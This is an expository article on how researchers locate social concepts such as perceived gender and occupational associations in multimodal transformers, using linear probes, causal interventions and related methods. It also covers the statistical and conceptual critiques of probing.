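# Locating social concepts in multimodal transformers with probes and causal interventions

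## What would it mean for a model to store a social concept in one place?

Multimodal transformers are neural networks that process more than one kind of input, most often images and text. Those that take images and text are called vision-language models (VLMs). Some VLMs only measure how well a caption fits an image, while generative VLMs answer questions about the image in sentences. Many of the images and captions in their training data are about people, so the trained models carry information about whether a face looks male or female to an observer, how old the person seems, what job the clothes suggest, and which of these tend to go together.

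Researchers who want to audit or change how a model handles a social concept have tried to locate it in the network. They train small classifiers on the network's internal vectors, delete parts of those vectors, or copy vectors from one run of the model into another. They often summarize their results with phrases such as "gender is stored at layer 12". That phrase can mean at least four different things, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how these networks work.

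### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in text and small square patches of pixels in images. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the sequence through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward block. The attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give to the others and mixes in a transformed copy of their vectors. The feed-forward block (also called an MLP, for multilayer perceptron) then transforms the vector at each position separately.

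Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, and the running total at a position is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write the total as a sum. Leaving normalisation steps aside, the vector at layer 12 is

h₁₂ = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + (Attn₂ + MLP₂) + … + (Attn₁₂ + MLP₁₂)

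where h₀ is the initial vector for the token, and Attn and MLP are the outputs of the attention heads and the feed-forward block in each layer. Anything that layer 5 adds is still in the sum at layer 12 unless a later addition cancels it. Much of the trouble with the word "where" comes from this.

A model contains two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. Activations are vectors that the model computes for each input and discards when the run ends. The residual stream consists of activations, and the heads and feed-forward blocks use matrices of weights to compute what they add to it.

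### CLIP, LLaVA and InstructBLIP

Much of this work is based on CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each encoder ends in a linear projection into a shared space. For a batch of N pairs, training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. The encoders process their inputs separately, and only their final vectors are compared. To classify a photograph, a user writes candidate captions such as "a photo of a nurse" and "a photo of a doctor" and picks the one whose vector is closest to the image's. Because a CLIP-type encoder outputs vectors rather than text, a social association in it has to show up in how close those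 vectors are to each other. For example, an image of a woman in scrubs might be closer to "nurse" than an image of a man in the same scrubs.

Generative VLMs often reuse such an encoder. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first version of LLaVA, in which CLIP's image encoder g turns a picture X into a grid of vectors Z = g(X). A single trained matrix W, the connector, converts these into H = W·Z, a sequence of vectors the same size as the word vectors of Vicuna, an open chat model. Vicuna processes the image vectors alongside the words of the question. The developers trained the connector first, then the connector and Vicuna together, keeping the encoder's weights frozen throughout.

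In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network and moved to a CLIP encoder for images of 336 by 336 pixels. The resulting model, LLaVA-1.5, has a 24-layer image encoder and, in its 7-billion-parameter version, a 32-layer language model, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). Both the encoder and the language model have a layer 12, so "layer 12" alone is ambiguous. The encoder divides each image into patches 14 pixels wide, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 image tokens. *OnceSelect* (2026), which fine-tunes the same model, takes these tokens from the encoder's second-to-last layer and maps them from 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions. Such a model does not use the encoder's last layer or CLIP's projection into the shared space, so a finding about either in CLIP does not automatically carry over.

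LLaVA's image encoder never receives the question. It takes the picture and nothing else, so for a given photograph the 576 vectors are identical whether the user asks about the person's gender or about the colour of the wall. If the answer about a person changes with the wording of the question, the change must arise inside the language model. The point goes a little further. Vicuna is a decoder-only model, in which each position can draw only on earlier positions. When the image comes first in the prompt, the vectors at the image positions cannot depend on the question at any layer of the language model either. (In training the original LLaVA, the developers put the image randomly before or after the first question, so the order is worth checking in any experiment.)

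InstructBLIP's connector is instead a Q-Former, a small transformer with a fixed set of learned query vectors, typically 32 or 64 according to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026). Each query gathers information from all of the encoder's output and condenses it into one vector, and a linear projection passes these few vectors to the language model. In *InstructBLIP*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2023) also feed the text of the instruction into the Q-Former, where it interacts with the queries. Without this text, one version of the model fell from 70.4 to 63.4 on ScienceQA, a benchmark of science questions. The image encoder stays frozen and receives only the picture, as in LLaVA, but the connector's output now depends on what the user asked, so a classifier that detects gender in that output after one question might fail after another. The queries also aren't tied to fixed patches of the picture, whereas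 each of LLaVA's image tokens starts from one.

### An attribute in a picture and an association in the weights

Barez and colleagues define a concept as a "distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can identify across contexts. Here, a social concept is either a category that people apply to people (perceived gender, age, race, occupation, emotion) or an association between such categories. Whether a concept is a category or an association determines what kind of location it can have.

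Each time a model processes a photograph of a nurse in blue scrubs beside a hospital bed, it computes from the pixels that the nurse looks like a woman. That information is specific to the picture and exists only in the model's activations. The weights contain whatever lets the model recognise women in general, but nothing about this woman. If cropping the photograph removes the head and every other sign of gender, and the model still writes "she", the pronoun comes from an association between nurses and women in the training data rather than from the picture. Between runs, that association can persist only in the weights.

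Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, make a similar distinction for facts. They reserve "storage" for facts from the training data that a model's weights hold, and use "transfer" for the movement of information from the prompt through those weights to the answer. One of their examples pairs a photograph of Christopher Nolan with a request to name a film by "this director". The model gets the director's identity from the photograph and the film from its weights.

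A single answer seldom shows whether a model relied on a person's apparent gender or on an association with their occupation. If the nurse in a picture is visibly a woman and the model writes "she", the pronoun may come from the face, the scrubs, or both. Experiments need pictures that separate these cues, such as a male nurse or a nurse whose face is hidden.

### Four meanings of "stored at layer 12"

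Suppose a researcher gives the photograph of the nurse to LLaVA-1.5 and reports that gender is stored at layer 12 of the language model.

The weakest reading is that gender is *decodable* at layer 12, meaning that a classifier given only that layer's activations predicts the perceived gender of the person better than suitable baselines do. This is tested by using labelled photographs to train a linear probe, which is a linear classifier, on the frozen model's activations. In the nurse example, a probe trained on other people's pictures outputs "woman". This doesn't show whether anything later in the network depends on the information. Probes may well give the same result at layers 8, 15 and 20, because the residual stream accumulates information across layers.

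A stronger reading is that the model *uses* the information at layer 12, so changing it there changes the output in the predicted way. To test this, the researcher removes the gender information from the activations, or copies in the activations from a run on a photograph of a male nurse (activation replacement), and checks that "she" turns into "he" while the answer about the colour of the scrubs stays the same. Barez and colleagues include a similar requirement in their definition of a feature, which has to be both predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it. Replacing the whole residual stream at layer 12 replaces everything the first twelve layers have added to it, so even a clean result does not show which of them supplied the gender information.

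That is a claim about where the information was *written*. To support it, the researcher has to isolate what layer 12 itself adds and show that these additions carry the information, for instance by ablating one component (replacing its output with zero or its average) and finding that the information disappears from later layers. The claim also has to specify a token position. In the example, an attention head at layer 12 may copy gender from the image tokens that cover the nurse's face to the last word of the question. The head has then written gender at that word, although the image tokens had carried it since the encoder.

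The fourth reading, that layer 12 *holds the concept in its weights*, makes sense only for the association between nurses and women, because no weight records the gender of this particular nurse. The evidence would be a change to layer 12's weights that weakens the association across many pictures of nurses and many wordings of the question, while the model still recognises visible women and scrubs. If ablating the feed-forward block at layer 12 makes "she" rarer for nurses whose faces are not visible, that block's weights are a candidate, but the block may only be passing on an association that earlier weights produced.

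The four claims can be true of different layers of the same model. The weights of layer 5 might store the association between scrubs and "woman". Layer 5 would then write "woman" into the residual stream when the input contains scrubs, and a probe could decode it from layer 5 to the top. The attention head that turns it into a pronoun might be in layer 20. A researcher who probed only layer 12 would report layer 12, which would be correct only in the sense that the concept can be decoded there.

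Under every reading, storing a concept "in one place" also requires that other places do not do the same job. Barez and colleagues point out that finding a direction in activation space that steers a language model towards or away from refusing does not show that this direction is the only representation of refusal, or a complete one. Success at one layer therefore has to be compared with tests at the others.

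### Sparse autoencoders

A probe requires the researcher to name the concept beforehand and supply labels for it, but a sparse autoencoder requires neither. This auxiliary network approximates an activation h as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, h ≈ D·z, where the columns of D are directions and most of the numbers in z are zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many entries at once. Afterwards a person or a program looks at the inputs that activate an entry most strongly and gives it a name, such as "hospital staff". Researchers developed the method mainly on language models and, as *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* records, have since extended it to CLIP. Barez and colleagues report that in a poorly tuned dictionary 10 to 50 per cent of the entries hardly ever activate, and that a specific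 entry can absorb a general one. With social concepts, absorption could mislead a researcher. A "woman" entry might fail to activate on pictures of female nurses because a "nurse" entry already includes that direction, and a researcher who watched only the "woman" entry would conclude that the model had not encoded gender. Until someone intervenes on a named entry, it is evidence only of what is present in the activations.

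### Labelled image sets

Researchers need labelled pictures to say that a probe or an intervention has found "gender", and three image sets recur. FACET, the most detailed of them, contains 32,000 images with 50,000 labelled people. In *FACET*, Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues (2023) asked trained annotators to assign each person to one of 52 classes, mostly occupations, sports and pastimes. Annotators could add a second class in unclear cases, such as a person in scrubs who could be a doctor or a nurse. For perceived gender presentation, they chose between more stereotypically female attributes, more stereotypically male attributes, and attributes outside the binary. They also marked age group (under 25, 25 to 65, over 65) and skin tone on a ten-step scale, and could answer that an attribute was impossible to determine. The terms of use prohibit training on the annotations, which on a plain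 reading rules out fitting a probe to them.

FairFace (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2019) is a set of 108,501 face images assembled to balance seven race groups. Its gender labels are male and female, and its nine age bands run from 0–2 to 70+ (*Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition*, 2024). Three crowd workers judged each face, and the label is the answer that at least two of them gave. The developers then trained a model on these labels and rechecked by hand the faces where its predictions differed from the labels, so mistakes common to both could remain. Close-ups of faces suit tests of perceived gender, but they show little of a person's workplace, which limits their use for testing the nurse association. Kärkkäinen and Joo treat race as something annotators can judge from physical appearance, while Gustafson and colleagues leave it out of FACET because they do not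 consider it a visually salient category.

MS COCO is a general collection of captioned photographs and was not made for studying gender. Researchers added gender labels later, at first by deriving them from the captions. A newer set of labels covers 28,000 people in 16,000 images and includes skin tone. Gustafson and colleagues describe such demographic labels as often noisy, because they come from untrained annotators or are inferred from captions. If a caption writer assumes that a nurse seen from behind is a woman, a label derived from that caption will reflect the association between nurses and women. LLaVA's developers generated its instruction data from COCO images, so a test on COCO may use pictures on which the model trained.

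## How does a linear probe read an attribute out of a layer?

To follow an attribute through a network, researchers train a linear probe at every layer and compare the probes' accuracies. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) credits the method to Alain and Bengio (2016), who used it to track how separable object classes became from layer to layer in convolutional image networks. Language-model researchers adopted it widely, and a few groups, including Salin and colleagues (2022), then applied it to models that process both images and text.

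In *Localization vs. Semantics*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2022) fitted linear classifiers for 620 object attributes, such as colour and material, on three encoders trained on images with text (CLIP, OFA and FLAVA) and two trained on images alone. Mean average precision was 61 to 62 per cent for the encoders trained with text and 53 to 54 per cent for the image-only encoders. CLIP was also trained on far more images than the image-only encoders, which used only ImageNet-1k, so language may not be the reason for the gap.

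### From photographs to a curve

Suppose each photograph shows one person, with the label y = 1 for "woman" and y = 0 for "man". The researcher freezes the weights of LLaVA-1.5, runs every photograph through it with the same question, and saves the activations after each of the 24 encoder blocks, at the connector's output, and after each of the 32 language-model layers. That gives 57 places to probe.

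At each place a photograph yields 576 image-token vectors. In the language model each vector has 4,096 numbers, so one photograph produces about 2.4 million numbers per layer, far too many for a classifier that has to learn from a few hundred pictures. The usual remedy is to average over the tokens (pooling):

x = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

The researcher then standardises each dimension, using the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the training photographs:

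x̃ = (x − μ) / σ

Theodoridis and colleagues standardised the activations because their spread differs a good deal between layers, which can make some probes harder to train than others. Standardising does not change whether a flat boundary can separate the two groups.

The probe itself is usually a logistic regression. It turns a weighted sum of the dimensions into a probability that the label is "woman":

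p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x̃ + b))

Training chooses the weights w and the offset b to minimise

−(1/N) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

The first term is large when the probe is confident and wrong. The second is the regularisation, which keeps the weights small. It matters because with 4,096 dimensions and 200 photographs some flat boundary will almost always separate the training set perfectly, even if the labels are random. Training accuracy is therefore worthless as evidence. The researcher picks λ on a validation set and reports accuracy on a third set that played no part in either step. (Control tasks with random labels check how much a probe can learn by memorising.)

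The fitted weights also define a direction, which is w/σ (divided dimension by dimension) in the units of the original activations. Moving an activation along this direction raises the probe's score for "woman".

Repeating all this at the 57 places gives a curve of accuracy by layer. To compare attributes with different numbers of classes, Theodoridis and colleagues rescale accuracy a by the accuracy c of random guessing:

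a′ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

When accuracy is rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 100 per cent, a gender probe that is right 75 per cent of the time and a five-class probe that is right 60 per cent of the time both score 50 per cent. Qwen3-VL, one of the models tested, feeds vectors from four depths of its encoder into several layers of its language model, so its layers, shown on the horizontal axis, do not form a single sequence.

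### How the set-up changes the curve

Averaging over tokens discards the layout of the picture. Theodoridis and colleagues measured the effect using scenes from the CARLA driving simulator, where versions of a scene differ in only one respect. In one series, a truck ahead has either its left or its right indicator on. Probes on the averaged encoder activations scored close to chance. The researchers then averaged the left and right parts of the picture separately and joined the two vectors. At a distance of five metres, this raised chance-corrected accuracy in the encoder to about 85 per cent in Ovis2.5 and 73 per cent in Qwen3-VL. Someone who tried only the plain average would have wrongly concluded that these encoders lose the information.

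Pooling can cause other problems with photographs of people. A nurse at the far end of a ward covers only a few of the 576 tokens, so the bed and the walls dominate the average. If a man and a woman are both in the picture, the average mixes information about them. Averaging only the tokens inside one person's outline should help with both problems, although attention will have mixed some information about the surroundings into those tokens.

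In the language model, the researcher also has to choose which token position to probe. Options include the image tokens and the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts the first word of its answer. This choice affects how the results can be interpreted. On the plain average, the indicator probes' accuracy jumped from roughly 10 to 90 per cent within one or two middle layers, but the vector at those layers also included the last token. The information may have been in the image tokens all along, in a form that averaging hid, and the jump may mark the layer at which it reached the last token.

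Unlike LLaVA's image tokens, the last token depends on the wording of the question. In *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, Yu and Lee (2025) showed LLaVA-1.5 pictures of dogs, always asking whether the image shows an animal, and trained a probe at each language-model layer to predict the breed from the last token. They then kept the probes fixed and changed the question. Accuracy barely changed at layers 1 to 4 but fell in the middle layers. Just replacing "show" with "feature" lowered it by about 40 per cent at layer 13. Accuracy recovered from around layer 14, unless the new question also changed the right answer from yes to no (by asking about a plane, for example).

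Another variant kept the question but changed the answer format from yes or no to 1 or 0. Accuracy rose between layers 12 and 15 and then declined. Yu and Lee conclude that LLaVA-1.5 processes the image at layers 1 to 4, combines it with the wording at layers 5 to 11, determines an answer at layers 12 to 15 and formats it in later layers. LLaVA-NeXT showed a similar pattern. In Qwen2-VL, the wording mattered from layer 2, and the phase they attribute to reasoning ran from about layer 10 to layer 20.

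The measurement doesn't fully support the stage names. A fixed probe fails when the activations move across its boundary, which can happen even when a new probe could still decode the breed perfectly. The drop Yu and Lee found at layer 13 shows that the wording changes the last token's activations there, but it doesn't show that the model has lost the breed or is processing the wording. Training and testing a gender probe with the same question, or training it on many wordings, would help avoid this problem.

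How the researcher divides the pictures also matters. If photographs of one nurse are in both the training and test sets, a probe can classify her correctly by recognizing her particular features, so all pictures of a person should be in the same set. Theodoridis and colleagues applied this principle to places, training on some simulated towns and testing on another. They also tested their probes on real street photographs from the nuScenes collection. Probes for whether a pedestrian was present scored between 82 and 98 per cent on 168 photographs, depending on the model. Probes for the number of pedestrians scored between 62 and 90 per cent, but on only 52 photographs.

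### A gender probe on 200 images

Small test sets make comparisons between layers unreliable. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) fitted a logistic regression to the image-token activations of 200 pictures of people whose gender was clearly visible. They used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the pictures into five groups and tests each group with a probe trained on the other four. The probe was right for 97 per cent of the pictures at layer 4 and 94.5 per cent at layer 16, a difference of five pictures. A reader could mistake layer 4 for the place where the model keeps gender, although the researchers used the probe to cross-check another measure and did not claim to have located gender with it.

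The two figures correspond to 194 and 189 correct pictures, a gap of five. A standard way to express the uncertainty of such a proportion p from n pictures is the Wilson interval, which at 95 per cent confidence (z = 1.96) is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

This gives 93.6 to 98.6 per cent for layer 4 and 90.4 to 96.9 per cent for layer 16. The intervals overlap, but that alone doesn't show whether the probes differ in accuracy, because both intervals come from the same 200 pictures. A better test uses only the pictures on which the two probes disagree and treats each disagreement as a coin toss.

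In the case most favourable to layer 4, there are five such pictures and its probe is right on all of them. Five fair tosses all land the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625. In the least favourable case, the 6 errors at layer 4 and the 11 at layer 16 fall on different pictures, and the probability of a split at least that uneven is about 0.33. We can't tell from the published accuracies where the actual probability lies between these extremes, but it is above the usual threshold of 0.05 throughout the range. The calculation is also slightly generous to the gap, because the five training sets overlap. If each layer were tested on separate pictures, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of this size would require about 1,000 pictures per layer.

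Even if a larger study confirmed the gap, it would not show that the gender information originates at layer 4. The image tokens enter the language model with whatever the encoder and connector put into them, and in most VLMs no further information about the picture is added later. Gender may well have been just as decodable at the connector's output or halfway up the encoder, but testing this would require probes at those points. The figure at layer 16 may be lower because the layers in between keep adding to the residual stream, which can make the boundary harder to find with 160 training pictures even if no gender information is removed.

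### What linear probes find in whole models, and what they miss

Broad visual categories can be decoded at almost every layer. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) averaged the image tokens at various layers of LLaVA-NeXT's language model and trained probes to distinguish the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The probes did about as well as classifiers trained on the output of strong self-supervised image encoders. When the researchers set all image tokens to zero at a layer after the twelfth, the model's descriptions remained as coherent as before. They take this to mean that the relevant information has moved to the text tokens by then. Coherence is a loose criterion, because a fluent description can be wrong about the picture. If they are right, though, the classes can still be decoded from image tokens that the model has stopped using.

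The driving study covers more of the architecture, with probes on every encoder block, the connector and every language-model layer of six models, all below 4 billion parameters. Each concept had 400 training and 50 test scenes per class at each distance. For pedestrians within 20 metres, the probes decoded presence almost perfectly from the middle-to-late encoder layers onwards. Accuracy was lower at 30 to 50 metres and only partly recovered in later layers. The number of pedestrians became easier to decode inside the language model. In Ovis2.5, chance-corrected accuracy at 10 metres rose from 67.6 per cent at layer 12 to about 87.8 per cent at layer 16.

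The direction a pedestrian was facing was much harder to decode. Probes on the plain average did poorly at every layer of every model. Separate averages for the left and right of the picture gave some signal in the middle encoder layers at five metres, mainly in Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL, but it faded in later layers. The layout of the encoder's tokens thus contained some of the information needed to infer the direction, but the language model did not turn it into a form that a linear probe could read at the last token.

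Low accuracy may therefore mean that the model lacks the information, that the pooling destroyed it, or that it is present in a form no flat boundary can separate. The last of these could easily happen with age. If activations vary along a single direction from young to old, a two-class probe for people in their thirties against everyone else would fail, because children lie on one side of the group and pensioners on the other, and the probe has only one boundary. A probe with a separate score for each age band, or a regression on age in years, would succeed on the same activations. Rajaram and colleagues mention a more awkward geometry in language models, where the days of the week appear not to be encoded linearly.

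A model can answer incorrectly even when a probe's accuracy is high. When asked which indicator was on at a distance of five metres, InternVL3.5 did little better than chance, while a probe on the last token of its final layer was nearly always right. Theodoridis and colleagues call this a cognitive failure, and they call it a perceptual failure when the probe fails too.

### Other ways to obtain a direction

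A researcher who wants a gender direction doesn't have to train a classifier. The simplest alternative is to subtract the average activation for men from the average for women:

d = μ_women − μ_men

This difference of means includes everything that distinguishes the two sets of pictures on average. If more of the women wear scrubs, scrubs will be part of d. A trained probe can give scrubs little or no weight when they add nothing to the other evidence. When both groups have the same bell-shaped spread, with covariance matrix Σ, the ideal probe direction is Σ⁻¹d, which corrects for dimensions that vary together. Estimating Σ takes many pictures, so the plain difference can be safer with a small sample.

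Concept activation vectors, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, begin with a linear classifier. The researcher collects pictures that show a concept and random pictures that don't, separates their activations at one layer, and takes the vector v perpendicular to the boundary. What the method adds is a measure of sensitivity. If s is the model's score for some output, such as "nurse", as a function of the activations x at that layer, then

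S = ∇s(x) · v

is the rate at which the score rises as x moves towards the concept. The researcher reports the share of nurse pictures for which S is positive, and repeats the procedure with other random pictures to check that the result is not an accident of the sample. A positive S for the concept "woman" would mean that a small push towards "woman" raises the score for "nurse". A probe's accuracy contains no such information about the output.

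Directions can also come from text, without labelled images. In CLIP, where the final image and text vectors share a space, subtracting the vector for "a photo of a man" from the vector for "a photo of a woman" gives a direction, but it is comparable only with the final image vectors. For a generative VLM, Marin-Llobet and colleagues took the difference between the model's average embeddings of female and male terms. They also built a second direction from pictures of visibly female and male people. Directions from text and images need not agree. In LLaVA-NeXT, Rajaram and colleagues added directions for ImageNet classes to the image tokens to test whether the model's descriptions would change accordingly. Differences of means from images worked, but directions from text did no better than random vectors.

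A recent method uses the language model itself as the probe. De Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, start from the fact that a model answering "Which word best describes the color of this object?" is already classifying the object, with the words of its vocabulary as classes. They calculate how the model's internal vector just before the answer responds to small changes in the image tokens that cover the object, and average the result over a few pictures. This gives a matrix J, and with it a linear score for each word t:

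z_t = u_t · J(v − v₀)

Here v is the average of the object's image tokens, v₀ is the average of v over the pictures used to estimate J, and u_t is the vector the model uses to score word t as its next output. Similarly, the direction from "man" to "woman" would be Jᵀ(u_woman − u_man). The estimate doesn't require labels because it uses the model's own processing of the question instead, but for rare attributes it does require pictures that show them.

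The table gives their results for Qwen3-VL-4B on two tasks, naming an object's colour and naming the object. Accuracy is the share of correct choices among four options. Steering is the share of cases in which adding the direction to the image tokens changed the model's answer to the intended one. All methods used the same step size.

| Method | Images per concept | Colour: accuracy (%) | Colour: steering (%) | Name: accuracy (%) | Name: steering (%) |
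|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class means | 16 | 49.4 | 19.8 | 84.0 | 21.3 |
| Trained probe | 16 | 55.0 | 26.0 | 86.8 | 9.7 |
| Text embeddings | 0 | 51.7 | 6.8 | 61.4 | 4.7 |
| Decoder-as-a-Probe | 16 | 72.5 | 83.5 | 78.7 | 43.8 |
| The model's own answer | – | 90.0 | – | 82.3 | – |

Sixteen images per concept is very little for training a probe. With 256, the trained probe's steering rate for colour rises to 57 per cent, still well below that of Decoder-as-a-Probe with 16. Decoder-as-a-Probe also has limits, because the model is not linear. When de Senneville and colleagues tested it on a wide range of words instead of a few options, its top-ranked word matched the model's actual next word only about a third of the time.

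The trained probe identified object names more accurately than the model's own answers did, yet adding the probe's direction changed the model's answer in fewer than one case in ten. With 256 images per concept, the rate fell to 5 per cent.

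## What does a high probe accuracy show, and what else could produce it?

The gender probe of Marin-Llobet and colleagues classified 97 per cent of the pictures correctly at layer 4. This does not by itself show that the model represents gender there, because a probe is also a trained model, and part of its success may come from its own training. It might have memorised people or learned to detect clothes. Gender might also be so easy to predict from a photograph that a probe could succeed with almost any set of numbers computed from the pixels.

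Researchers who study language models have argued about such explanations for years. According to Truong's summary in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), Yonatan Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* (2022) groups the recurring criticisms of probing under baselines, the complexity of the probe, the choice of task and dataset, and the gap between correlation and causation. Most of the experiments use text, but the reasoning also applies to photographs.

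### Memorised people

The usual test case was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe receives a language model's activation for a word and predicts whether the word is a noun, a verb or something else. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains that the probe could do well just by learning that "walk" is a verb, without using anything the model computed about the sentence.

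In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, kept it the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Grammar doesn't help with this control task because the tags are random, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

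On activations from ELMo, a recurrent language model, a linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Its extra 0.1 points of accuracy on parts of speech are therefore very weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely lowered accuracy. Dropout, a popular way to restrain probes by randomly switching off units during training, did not reliably raise selectivity.

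With photographs, the natural counterpart of a word is a person. Suppose a researcher has ten photographs of each of 100 people, tosses a coin for each person, and gives all ten photographs the resulting label. The probe trains on eight photographs per person and predicts the labels of the other two. If it recognises 70 of the people in the new photographs and guesses for the rest, its control accuracy is

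0.70 × 100 + 0.30 × 50 = 85 per cent

If the same kind of probe scores 96 per cent on gender, its selectivity is 11 points. Suppose stronger regularisation lowers the gender score to 94 per cent, and the probe now recognises only 20 people. Control accuracy falls from 85 to 60 per cent, so selectivity rises to 34 points. The second probe is slightly less accurate, but it provides better evidence.

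This control needs the same people in the training and test sets. If the test set contains only new people, no probe can predict their coin tosses, so the control accuracy is 50 per cent whatever the probe has memorised. The same happens if every photograph gets its own coin toss. Splitting the data by person prevents a gender probe from scoring well by memorising individuals. The control task is more useful where such a split is impossible, for example when all the pictures come from a handful of hospital wards and the probe could memorise which label goes with each ward.

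Critics have questioned what control accuracy measures. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used prompts to turn the language model itself into the probe. This probe scored 74.48 per cent on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech, although the paper's other tests had suggested that it was the most selective of the probes compared. The paper concluded that random labels do not guarantee that control accuracy comes from the probe alone. This is a serious worry with faces, because an image encoder that separates individual faces well makes it easy to attach a random label to each person. Low selectivity may therefore reflect a good encoder as much as an overpowered probe.

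Hewitt and Liang treat selectivity as depending on both the probe and the activations, and they used it to compare layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0 points). They suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer. An early layer of a VLM could give higher probe accuracy on gender for a similar reason, if individual people are easier to tell apart there.

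A difference of means has no capacity to tune, so a control designed for trained probes is less suited to it. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) uses two controls for this case, one with shuffled labels and one with random directions, and compares each result with the spread of its own control. The spread matters because a random direction can separate a small set of pictures quite well by luck.

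### The effort behind the accuracy

Two probes with the same accuracy may have needed very different amounts of data to reach it. Voita and Titov (2020) turn this difference into a measure in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels. The measure is the number of bits she must send so that Bob can recover all the labels.

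In the online version, Alice sends a first block of labels uncompressed, which costs one bit per label when there are two classes. Both of them then train an identical probe on that block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so a label predicted with 95 per cent confidence costs 0.07 bits and one to which the probe gave only 5 per cent costs 4.3. After each block they retrain on everything sent so far. With K classes and a first block of t₁ labels, the total is

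L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label | activation, earlier labels)

where the sum runs over all labels after the first block. The invented figures in this table compare gender with a random label per person, for 1,000 photographs of 100 people.

| Photographs | Gender: bits per label | Gender: total bits | Random label: bits per label | Random label: total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
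| 101–200 | 0.50 | 50 | 0.95 | 95 |
| 201–400 | 0.30 | 60 | 0.80 | 160 |
| 401–1,000 | 0.20 | 120 | 0.50 | 300 |
| All | | 330 | | 655 |

With enough photographs the two probes might be equally accurate, but the random labels take twice as many bits to encode because the probe has to learn them person by person. A second version, the variational code, directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, so a complicated probe adds more bits than a simple one.

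Voita and Titov tested this on the same ELMo data. At the first layer, accuracy was 97.5 per cent on parts of speech and 91.9 per cent on the control task, but the variational code took 85,000 bits for the real tags and 470,000 for the random ones. For the plain word vectors below that layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3 against 93.7 per cent), but the code for the random tags was still longer. When the random seed changed, the layers kept the same order by code length, but the two upper layers swapped places by accuracy. That stability would be valuable for a comparison like the one between layers 4 and 16 in a gender study.

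*Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) also applies the method to demographic attributes, using the online code. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes both versions of the method.

### Information that was in the photograph all along

Anyone who looks at the photograph of the nurse can usually say whether she looks like a woman. The pixels therefore contain that information before the model has computed anything. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, built a general objection to probing on this observation. They use mutual information, the amount by which one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For an attribute A, a photograph X and the activations h(X) that a model computes from it,

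I(A; h(X)) ≤ I(A; X)

Processing an input can lose information about the attribute but cannot add any. If the model also gives different inputs different activations, one could in principle reconstruct the input from its activations, so they contain as much information about the attribute as the input does. Pimentel and colleagues argue that this assumption is mild for sentences, leaving aside the limited precision of computer arithmetic, and it is about as mild for photographs. Under this assumption, a perfect probe would have the same accuracy at every layer from encoder to answer.

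Real curves rise and fall because real probes are limited. A rise means that the attribute has become easier to extract, or, if the researcher probes only one token, that attention has brought information there from other tokens. (The inequality compares activations with the whole input, so it does not stop a single position from gaining information.)

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that if the aim is to estimate how much information the activations contain, the best probe is the most accurate one, however complex. This contradicts the usual advice to keep probes simple. They also object to control tasks, because choosing probes for selectivity favours those that memorise poorly, and memorising is part of knowing a language.

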